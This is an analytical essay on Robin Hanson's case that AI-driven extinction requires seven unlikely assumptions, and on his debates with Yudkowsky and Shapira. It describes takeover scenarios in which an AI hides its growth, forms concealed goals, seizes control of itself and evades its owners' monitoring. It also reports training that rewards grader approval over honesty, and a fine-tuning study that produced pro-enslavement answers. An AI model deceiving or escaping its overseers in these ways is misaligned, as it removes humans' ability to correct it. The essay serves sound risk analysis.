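# Robin Hanson's argument that AI doom requires a conjunction of unlikely assumptions

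## What Hanson argues and where the argument came from

Robin Hanson is an American economist who thinks that artificial intelligence is very unlikely to exterminate humanity in the way many people now fear. In the scenario he disputes, roughly, one AI system discovers how to improve itself, outgrows every rival within weeks or less, turns out to have goals its makers never intended, and kills everyone in the course of pursuing them. Hanson grants that this is logically possible, but objects that it requires many things to be true at once, most of them rare in the history of technology. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 essay in the online magazine Quillette, he put the probability at "much less than one percent". A conjunction of claims can never be more probable than its least probable member, so the strength of his argument depends largely on how unlikely the separate assumptions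 are and whether disaster really requires all of them.

Hanson teaches at George Mason University, and in 2023 he was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, he described himself as "conventional on methods and weird on topics". He looks for large, neglected questions and applies ordinary tools to them. His tools for AI are economics and the outside view. Economics lets him treat AI systems as somewhat like workers and somewhat like machines. The outside view means forecasting from how often similar things have happened before, rather than from a model of the case itself.

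The story owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because, he said, humanity was plainly not going to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Three years later he and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

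### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about this on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where both were writing. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within the century, though neither claimed to know the decade, and both expected it to speed up economic growth enormously. They disagreed about whether the growth would happen everywhere together or in one place. The question was also a practical one for Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, reports that his organisation (then the Singularity Institute) was asking for money on its website in 2006 to build its own self-improving AI. If a single small project could overtake the world, a small nonprofit had reason to try to be that project, and to worry about who else might be.

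The exchange began in 2008 as a series of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and each wrote further summaries up to 2013. The collected text runs to about 700 pages. Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom", a fast and local rise in one AI's abilities. Fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and local meant confined to one system or project while its rivals stayed behind. The system would end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around". It could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules. An AI could foom and still do as its owners asked, so getting from foom to human extinction requires further assumptions about the system's goals and what its owners do in the meantime.

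### Why Hanson came back to it in 2023

Hanson kept posting on the subject, in 2011, 2013, 2019 and 2022. ChatGPT then brought the old dispute a mass audience. Early in 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on the Bankless podcast in an episode titled "We're All Gonna Die", and one of the hosts later said it had given him an existential crisis. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, circulated a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. In *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson responded between 3 March and 17 April with two blog posts, an essay and two long interviews.

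Hanson (2023) opened the series on 3 March with *AI Risk, Again*, complaining that his Twitter feed was full of people saying that a system like ChatGPT might have killed everyone. He judges the foom story against history, in which single ventures and single innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. He allows that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry each probably came from one underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in human history, he replies, and each time large parts of the existing world rose together, whereas in the foom story one tiny part exterminates the rest. On 7 March he added a note on what language models still lacked. Even if a system trained to predict the next word reached human performance, he wrote, it would also need great skill at designing and testing new AI architectures before it could attempt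 to foom, and it might still fail.

In the same post, Hanson explains why he thinks the size of the probability matters. People who worry about extinction often reply that even a tiny chance of it would justify slowing AI down. He says this assumes that a slowdown would only postpone progress. In his view, regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios has blocked most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years, and he fears the same for AI. He also doubts that early preparation would help much. People in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century, and he thinks people in 2023 knew about as little about the details of future AI.

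Hanson's interview with the writer Richard Hanania followed ten days later. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1% and focused mostly on the burden of proof. In the scenario Hanson disputed, a venture that the world has hardly noticed grows so quickly that it takes over before anyone can react, and its priorities become random as it grows. Hanson said that, given the historical record, the first response has to be "that just doesn't happen", and that anyone who predicts it must overcome that starting point.

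Hanania objected that humans improve their world far faster than chimpanzees do, so a mind well above ours might improve things faster still. Hanson answered that people already look everywhere for the cheapest improvements and invest in the promising areas until returns there fall to roughly the level found elsewhere. This is why a fund that bought shares in the companies with the smartest staff would not beat the market. The growth we observe already reflects all this searching. A corporation is already a "superintelligence of sorts", more capable than any single person and able to improve itself, but it does so slowly. Anyone who predicts foom therefore needs to explain where a much easier way of improving something important would suddenly come from. That is a good question, but it doesn't show that no such way exists, and it assumes that past searchers and future AI systems have comparable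 means of searching.

A shorter blog post that spring argued that much fear of AI is really fear of the future in general, because our descendants' values would drift away from ours with or without AI. The Quillette essay, published on 14 April, ranks fears about AI from most to least reasonable. It puts foom last, although most of the followers who answered Hanson's Twitter poll had named it as their main worry. The essay gives the most compact statement of the assumptions, along with the figure. Three days later, on Bankless, Hanson told the same story at greater length as a sequence of events, and said how odd each one would be.

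### The seven assumptions

Hanson did not number his assumptions, and his lists differ slightly from one occasion to the next. Put together, they come to seven.

1. An AI finds a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method. This would be what Hanson calls a lump, a single innovation that brings a large share of progress at once, whereas most progress is the sum of many small gains.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks. Most innovations help with one narrow kind of work.
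3. It keeps working over many orders of magnitude. Usually an improvement runs out and people have to find another; on Bankless Hanson guessed that this one might have to last for ten orders of magnitude, a ten-billion-fold gain.
4. Rivals do not obtain it in time. No other project may copy or rediscover the method while the explosive growth lasts, although powerful techniques seldom stay secret inside one project for long.
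5. The system becomes an agent. It must plan and act in pursuit of its own goals, where most AI systems are tools that do set tasks.
6. Its goals change radically. A system that behaved as its owners wished must end up misaligned, with goals that conflict with theirs, and the change has to be large.
7. Its owners do not notice or stop it. The people who built the system, and who test and monitor it because they profit from it, must miss what is happening until it is too late.

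Assumptions 1 to 4 together give foom. The other three turn it into a catastrophe.

On Bankless, Hanson splits the seventh assumption into an early and a late stage, which makes it more demanding than it looks. Late in the process, the system may be clever enough to conceal its growth, or to seize control of itself and fight off anyone who tries to take it back. Early on it lacks that skill, so its owners have to see the changes and not care, or misread them as good news. *AI Risk, Again* makes the assumption a little easier to meet by mentioning that the explosion might be too quick for the usual tests, or that the system might have formed and hidden its intentions before the explosion began.

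The lists differ slightly. In Quillette, Hanson treats the big lump, the breadth and the secrecy as three rare properties of a technology, and says that a technology with all three must be rarer still. He mentions the many orders of magnitude there when describing foom, but not among his reasons for doubting it. *AI Risk, Again* also requires the enormously enlarged system to be extremely good at managing its own internal coordination, a problem for every large organisation. This condition is not among the seven. The Bankless version starts one step earlier, with somebody giving the system the job of improving itself, which Hanson said people had tried before, usually without much success.

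He reaches his figure by judging all seven assumptions together, comparing them with "prior experiences with related systems", rather than by estimating seven probabilities and multiplying them. So it is hard to say how far the figure would move if one assumption seemed more likely than it did in 2023.

### What he expects instead

Hanson still thinks AI could transform the economy. He divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In the present mode, it doubles about every fifteen years. If past patterns hold, *AI Risk, Again* predicts that some time in the next few centuries the economy will go through a transition lasting around a decade, after which it will double every few months or faster. Hanson finds this speed credible partly because a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. He thinks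 the most likely cause is AI, perhaps in the form of "ems", emulations of particular human brains running on computers. Another transition, to even faster growth, might come within a year or two of the first. Unlike in foom, the whole economy would speed up together, and the decade-long transition would give people time to find faults in their systems by ordinary testing.

In that economy, Hanson expects something like present-day capitalism under law. Many firms supply many AIs, and the best AI in any field has competitors nearly as good. Makers and customers roughly choose an AI's values, and they keep checking its behavior because they suffer most of the harm when it misbehaves. Where outsiders would suffer more, Hanson suggests in Quillette that liability could be widened and insurance made compulsory. He compares the worst failures to a military coup, or to managers stealing from a firm's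 owners. Economists use the term "agency rents" for the extra that managers can take for themselves because owners cannot watch everything. Hanson thinks these rents might be two or four times higher with AIs in charge of ventures, and that humans could afford this in an economy growing so fast, provided each venture remained a small part of the economy.

Hanson accepts that AI could still go badly for many people. A sudden shift to an AI economy could wipe out the wages of almost everyone who owns no share of it, and most humans might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a global portfolio of AI-related assets if robots abruptly took most jobs. A coalition of AIs and their human allies might also seize everyone else's property, and most humans might die then too. He notes that such seizures have happened before and remain possible with or without AI.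 The figure in Quillette is his estimate for the foom scenario only, not for everything that could go badly wrong.

### Hanson's position since 2023

The most recent estimate dates from July 2024, when Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gives his own probability of doom as about 50% and Hanson's as below 1%. "Doom" is a looser word than "foom", so this may be a slightly stronger claim than Hanson's 2023 one, though neither man seems to have discussed the difference. Hanson's timetable was also long. In Shapira's published excerpts, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson says the measure to watch is the share of jobs AI can do more cheaply than people, and that it is "not at all crazy" to think humans will still be better at some jobs in 2100.

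Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. Its first two thirds are roughly the story that circulated on Overcoming Bias and its sister site LessWrong between 2005 and 2008, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. Hanson read the book in a day and replied at once. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises its central argument as the claim that nobody can predict what a powerful AI will want, because knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He objects that this proves too much. It would apply equally to any descendants of ours who change through selection or training, including human ones, and we do not usually conclude that they will murder everyone weaker than themselves. He also doubts that past training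 predicts nothing about what an AI will want, and that people can influence it only at the start. They might have a long period in which to watch what it does and reward the behaviour they like.

The reply concerns the sixth assumption and, to some extent, the seventh. It does not address whether one system could outrun the rest of the world, the central question in 2008, and it contains no new probability. During September and October 2026 Hanson wrote mainly about cultural drift, his worry that societies now change their norms with too little feedback on whether the changes work. One post, from 25 September, is titled "Don't Other AIs". He had already made that plea in Quillette, where "othering" means treating a group as dangerous because it is different. He appears to have published no revision of his 2024 estimate, which was below one percent.

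## Could one AI pull far ahead of all the others?

A single AI could outgrow the rest of the world only if its makers had one very large innovation (assumption 1) that helps with nearly every kind of task (2), keeps producing gains through many orders of magnitude (3) and stays unavailable to rivals in the meantime (4). Hanson set out most of his reasons for doubting this in November 2008, starting with an imaginary company.

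In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the collected text of the exchange, Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each round of better tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson agrees that tools sometimes improve each other quickly. But he says such bursts usually run out, and no more than three in human history have lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

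The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead thought the team failed because its output did too little to improve its own ability to do the work.

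### How innovation usually arrives

Hanson's more general evidence concerns how much progress comes from a few big jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies how AI may develop, he recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Similarly, the few most-cited academic papers collect a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern hardly varies between fields.

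In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, since centuries of accumulated Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied in a post titled *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquakes. He said that two large lumps of progress in a row would be stronger evidence, as would citation data showing that machine learning was lumpier than other fields.

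The citation test is weaker than it looks. Hanson later added a note acknowledging that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. Every field would then show the same citation pattern, however lumpy its progress, though he thought this unlikely. A commenter pointed out that many of the small improvements behind the first atomic bomb added nothing to any weapon's yield until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. So small steps can produce a sudden result if nothing works until the last one is in place. Even so, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to make a large jump than other technologies, for which such jumps are extremely rare. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability in all areas.) The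 group treats the question as open.

Hanson told AI Impacts that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and that he expected intelligence, similarly, to be a large collection of not-quite-general tools. In 2008 he listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the second best. The gap is wider when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when information leaks, because competitors copy the leader. Shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Hanson thinks leaks explain why farming and industry produced much less extreme winners than early life did, when the first successful form seems to have wiped out every alternative.

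### Growth modes

The forecast of a transition lasting about a decade comes from a separate argument. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of total world output going back to two million BC. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry it would double every 6.3 years once the transition to that mode was complete. In the model that transition is still under way, which is why the observed doubling time is nearer fifteen years. Each mode is roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next step is similar, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

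Hanson estimates the length of the transition by assuming that it will be about as gradual as the industrial one. In his illustration, faster growth first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years. His later estimates vary. *Testing My Growth Model* has the change happening within five years, in a 2008 post he wrote "a few years at most", and by 2023 he was writing of roughly a decade. The length depends heavily on the assumption about gradualness. In the formula, the number for how sharply a new mode replaces the old one was 0.094 for industry but 2.4 for farming. With the farming value, the main part of the next switch would take a couple of months.

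These curves show the output of the whole world, but not who produces it. The model starts from something quite like UberTool, a small new sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy until it dominates. A sector that began as one millionth of the world economy and doubled every 2.3 weeks would match the rest in under a year. Hanson expects many firms to share that sector because farming and industrial methods spread in the past. So the history of growth makes a fast transition believable, but the claim that large parts of the world would rise together depends on assumption 4 being false.

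### Brains, and improvers that improve themselves

Yudkowsky's main precedent is the human brain. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, he notes that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet only humans built a civilisation. He thinks this "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He stresses "lightly" because the two lines separated long enough ago for many adaptations to build up. Hanson reads the research on human origins differently. He told AI Impacts that several modest changes to the brain made language and culture possible, and that accumulated culture accounts for the rest of the difference.

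The precedent also fits assumption 4 poorly. Yudkowsky himself points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that our ancestors moved steadily further ahead because their genetic improvements could not pass to chimpanzees. AI developers, however, can study one another's products and hire one another's staff.

Yudkowsky's second argument, which is stronger, concerns feedback. Human inventions have never let people enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself further. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The reactor ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was slow enough for its operators to control, because some of the neutrons arrived with a delay. Without the delay,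 the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. He offers this as an illustration, not as proof that minds behave the same way. It is not known how much further improvement each improvement would make possible.

The same reasoning applies to computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the literal result, but he thinks it would be odd for progress to keep its old pace once the researchers were speeding up too. In 2008 he went further and argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Extra hardware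 could add to the effect. He observed that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

All this supports assumptions 1 and 3. Yudkowsky's argument that one AI would then win relies mostly on speed. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in that time. In a less extreme case, a seven-day lead might grow into a large technological gap. He describes a local and a global version of the explosion and says he leans towards the local one, mainly because he expects very large returns on reinvestment. He concedes some ground on sharing. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers borrowed from each other, and he says that this and Hanson's argument had moved him "significantly" towards taking the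 global version seriously.

### Whether past trends can rule it out

A disagreement about method underlies this dispute. Yudkowsky answers Hanson's outside view with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. A trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, a growth curve produced by human engineers might not hold once those engineers are replaced.

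Liron Shapira put the objection more bluntly in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* in March 2023. To predict whether humanity would die out if someone accidentally dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, he wrote, you would work out the effects of the blast rather than reason that the economy has never changed in a few minutes before. Shapira suspects that people can tell whether an economic trend applies to a case only after analysing the mechanism in that case, and that the trend then adds little.

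Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered "no other basis for estimating such rates" and appealed only to uncertainty, and that the doom story also needed several other unlikely assumptions. Shapira replied that effective planning programs must exist among all possible AI designs and are probably fairly simple, and saw no reason why the path to one should be long.

The bomb example works because physicists can calculate a blast. Nobody can do the equivalent for self-improving software, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper presents the return on reinvestment as an open problem. So Shapira shows that the trend can't rule out foom, but gives little reason to think it likely. His answer on secrecy is weaker. He says a superintelligence wouldn't need to keep its innovation from others because it could build a productive economy of its own from scratch, but this assumes the lead that assumption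 4 has to explain.

Three past transitions are a thin basis for a forecast. Hanson also fitted a version with four growth terms, which put the next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years. In his preferred version, one way of estimating the date put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. The approach has had some success. Using only data up to 1900, the four-term version predicts 35-fold growth in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred version predicts 22-fold. The oldest figures are reconstructions from guesses about prehistoric population. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* who had modelled long-run growth formally wrote that, with data this bad, fancy mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

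### Who predicted better

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made smaller forecasts, some of which could be checked by 2023. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, went through them one at a time.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, brain emulation or other AI? | Emulation, marginally | Other AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
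| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have accumulated? | Yes | Mostly not | Unclear; leans to Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Depends on the reading; leans to Hanson |

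Overall, it judged that Hanson did a little better. The computing-power question may matter most for foom. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. But the computing power used for training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the gains depended on it. An AI that needs a vast data centre can't suddenly outgrow the world from somebody's basement. It could still do so from one of a few very rich companies, but the world would already have noticed the venture.

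Commenters disputed several of the scores. One sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, saying that two language models could not exchange what they knew except by one training on the other's outputs. Another agreed with Yudkowsky because developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch. One comment said Hanson had clearly won on computing power and large investments, and Yudkowsky on very general architectures. That last point weakens Hanson's case on breadth. He had expected many specialised tools, but one broad training method now produces models that write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. This makes Assumption 2 far easier to accept than it was in 2008. But the method is widely known, so its breadth hasn't given any one developer a monopoly.

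### The evidence of 2026

AI progress has sped up. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The evaluation group METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This makes the fast improvement in assumption 1 more plausible, although we can't tell from the rate alone whether it came from one big innovation or many small ones. Less than a year of faster progress is also weak evidence for assumption 3, for which Hanson guessed ten orders of magnitude.

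Some of the feedback Yudkowsky described is now visible too. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even so, this feedback loop is much tighter than Engelbart's, and it also bears on assumption 1.

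Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, looks more like a lump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. AI Impacts measures discontinuities by how many years of earlier progress they equal, and on that scale seven months is small. The jump also concerned one field of work, so it supports assumption 1 slightly and assumption 2 hardly at all.

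None of these findings shows one developer improving much faster than the rest. If the whole field speeds up together, the result is closer to Hanson's picture than to foom. On assumption 4, the most direct evidence comes from October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's version ten days earlier, with no human input. If so, Anthropic did not need to copy the main idea from OpenAI.

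The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only some months behind the strongest public ones. One reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation lets a rival gain much of the benefit of a method without learning the method, which counts against assumption 4. But it requires access to the stronger model's outputs. The leading developers all have better models that they haven't released, and a company trying to do what UberTool planned would keep its best model to itself.

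How reassuring these gaps are depends on the speed of the explosion. A rival six months behind would easily catch up during a ten-year transition. If the leader could go from ordinary to overwhelming in three weeks, the same rival would be far too late, and the leader would hardly need secrecy. Nothing in the 2026 figures comes close to that speed, but Yudkowsky argues that the pace before such an explosion would be a poor guide to the pace during it.

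## Would an AI gain its own goals without its owners noticing?

Even if one AI outgrew the rest of the world, the extinction scenario would still require it to become an agent (assumption 5) and develop goals that conflict with its owners' (6), without the owners noticing or stopping it (7). In 2023 Hanson thought all of this unlikely. Agency has since become much more plausible, while the evidence on conflicting goals and on whether owners would notice is mixed.

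### Tools and agents

On Bankless, Hanson said that most AI systems are tools that do particular jobs, while an agent thinks of itself as someone in the world, with a history, goals and a plan for its future. He added that we can attribute goals of a sort to any system based on its choices. A robot taxi's routes and how carefully it drives show how it trades speed against safety. We can't learn from this what it would do as a mountain climber, because it never climbs mountains. In Quillette, he doubted that capable AIs naturally turn into agents.

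Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a superintelligent system which didn't look like an agent would have a part that worked like one, so a small modification would turn the whole system into an agent. He didn't argue for this at any length, but he was right that the modification is small. A programmer can make a simple agent out of a language model without changing the model, by writing a program that gives it a goal, then repeatedly carries out the action it proposes, reports the result and asks for the next action.

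Companies now sell agents to the public. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than ten million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). Developers build agents on purpose because customers will pay for them. The extinction story requires only one agent, so it does not depend on whether most AI systems are still tools, as they may be if we count every spam filter.

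Acting for a user is different from having goals of one's own, though. An agent that books a flight plans several steps ahead and chooses between ways of doing it, but the goal came from the user and the job ends with the booking. Assumption 5 requires a system that keeps its goals from one task to the next and would pursue them even if nobody had asked. Neither Dots nor Muse is evidence of that. They do show that an AI wouldn't have to develop the ability to plan and act by some strange accident during its growth, since its makers would probably have built that in already, along with access to email and money. The main remaining doubt about assumption 5 is where the system's goals would come from, which is the subject of assumption 6.

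Hanson himself doesn't seem to rely much on agency. In Quillette, he declines to guess when AIs might turn from powerful tools into conscious agents, saying it wouldn't much affect his analysis.

### Do the goals change, or start out wrong?

As Hanson describes the doom scenario, a well-behaved AI ends up with effectively random goals, so humans are useful to it only for their atoms. He sees no reason to expect an AI's values to change that much as it grows.

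Hanson also thinks that AIs will start out fairly close to us. One of the Bankless hosts objected that children inherit something from their parents, while an AI has no evolutionary history and so begins with no values we would recognise. Hanson answered that firms build AIs for profit, mostly to fill social positions that humans held before, rather than picking them at random from all possible programs. An AI lawyer or housekeeper has to talk to its clients somewhat as a human one would. Language models, the most impressive systems of the time, were modelled on us from the beginning. Hanson was quite confident that our AIs would resemble us more than they would resemble anything built by aliens, but he conceded that this left open how closely they would resemble us.

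I don't think this gets him as far as he needs, and his own taxi example shows why.

 

If an AI lawyer behaves like a human lawyer, that shows us how it acts in legal work, but not how it would act if it were more powerful than everyone else. Hanson replies in Quillette that people also act strangely in strange situations and deceive when they can get away with it, which is why we test them in unusual situations, especially for deception. That works for situations a tester can stage convincingly, but it is hard to stage one in which the AI is stronger than the rest of the world.

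The main reply to assumption 6 is that an AI's goals need not change as it grows, because training may already have given it the wrong ones. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. For example, a system might learn to win the approval of the people who grade it when they meant it to learn honesty. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the graders can spot a false answer. Once the work becomes too hard for them to check, the system starts to behave differently, although its goal hasn't changed.

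This makes assumption 6 easier to satisfy, because the AI's goals could be faulty from the start and would not have to change radically. But it makes assumption 7 harder to satisfy in one respect. If the fault was there from the start, the owners must have missed it throughout testing and ordinary use, not just during a few weeks of explosive growth.

Training can produce broad faults that don't appear in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favour of AIs enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users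 in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

The experiment supports the idea that developers can instil something much broader than they intended. It is weaker evidence for a stable hidden goal, because four in five answers were still acceptable and a few plain questions were enough to elicit the unacceptable ones.

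### Would the owners notice?

Hanson's case against assumption 7 rests mostly on incentives. In Quillette, he says developers test and monitor their AIs in great detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. He admits competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but he thinks such cases are rare. He also relies on the forecast in *AI Risk, Again* of a decade-long transition, which he expects to give ordinary testing enough time to work.

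That decade is the time people would have without a foom. It doesn't help answer what the owners would notice during one, because that question already assumes much faster growth. Hanson came close to saying this on Bankless, where he suggested that people make the story fast mainly to explain why the owners miss it.

A firm's incentives are also incomplete, because liability deters only harm that somebody can later sue over, and nobody can sue after human extinction. A firm does have good reason to catch everyday misbehaviour, but this protects everyone else only if a dangerous system misbehaves in everyday ways before it causes a catastrophe.

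Hanson made his best point on this subject in the comments under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he complained that Shapira kept invoking an extremely intelligent AI. Such an AI exists only after the foom, so its intelligence cannot explain "why its owners fail to notice and control its early growth". This is a good objection to any story in which the AI outwits its makers from the first day.

One commenter replied that an AI's owners could miss its new goals through ordinary ignorance. The commenter wrote that developers in March 2023 had no good way to measure the qualities that might make a model dangerous, and nothing like a circuit breaker to halt training when a model crossed some limit. Developers might never build such a breaker, the commenter argued, because most of their staff did not expect sudden jumps in ability. Even if one did halt training, staff might test the half-trained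 model and find only the usual problems, and management might tell them to continue. Or the developers might stop to work on safety, and an impatient employee might take the design to a less careful rival.

Hanson disagreed, answering that almost every business tracks its revenue in great detail and would soon find out why if unhappy customers were leaving in large numbers. The commenter thought revenue was a poor way to detect faults, because firms struggle to connect a fall in revenue with a particular fault, customers often find it costly to switch, and few suppliers offer comparable software. Companies catch bugs in their payment and registration pages, which they watch closely, but the commenter said they miss plenty elsewhere. The commenter also doubted that a misaligned superintelligence would hurt its owner's revenue before trying to take over. That may be true, but it assumes an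 AI that is already very clever, which Hanson had just ruled out as an explanation for the early stage.

Another commenter gave two examples from ordinary software. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the internet, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty version in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. It dated from 2013 and became public in December 2021. Big companies with a lot to lose relied on both programs throughout. The commenter added that only one or two people had maintained OpenSSL, and worried that a misaligned AI might come from a small startup or a poorly funded foundation with similarly thin testing.

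These examples better illustrate how owners could miss an AI's wrong goals than how they could miss its rapid growth. Both flaws lay dormant while the software did its job, so owners had little to notice. The same would be true of a model that had the wrong goals from the start but behaved well in normal use. An AI in the middle of a foom would be far more conspicuous, because it would be doing much more work than before and probably using more computing power. Its owners might well notice how fast it was growing and still be wrong about what it would do with its abilities.

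### What developers caught and missed in 2026

Developers now test for much more than they did when Hanson and the commenters had this exchange. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long section on loss of control, including assessments of cheating and overreach. The report also covers testing by outside groups.

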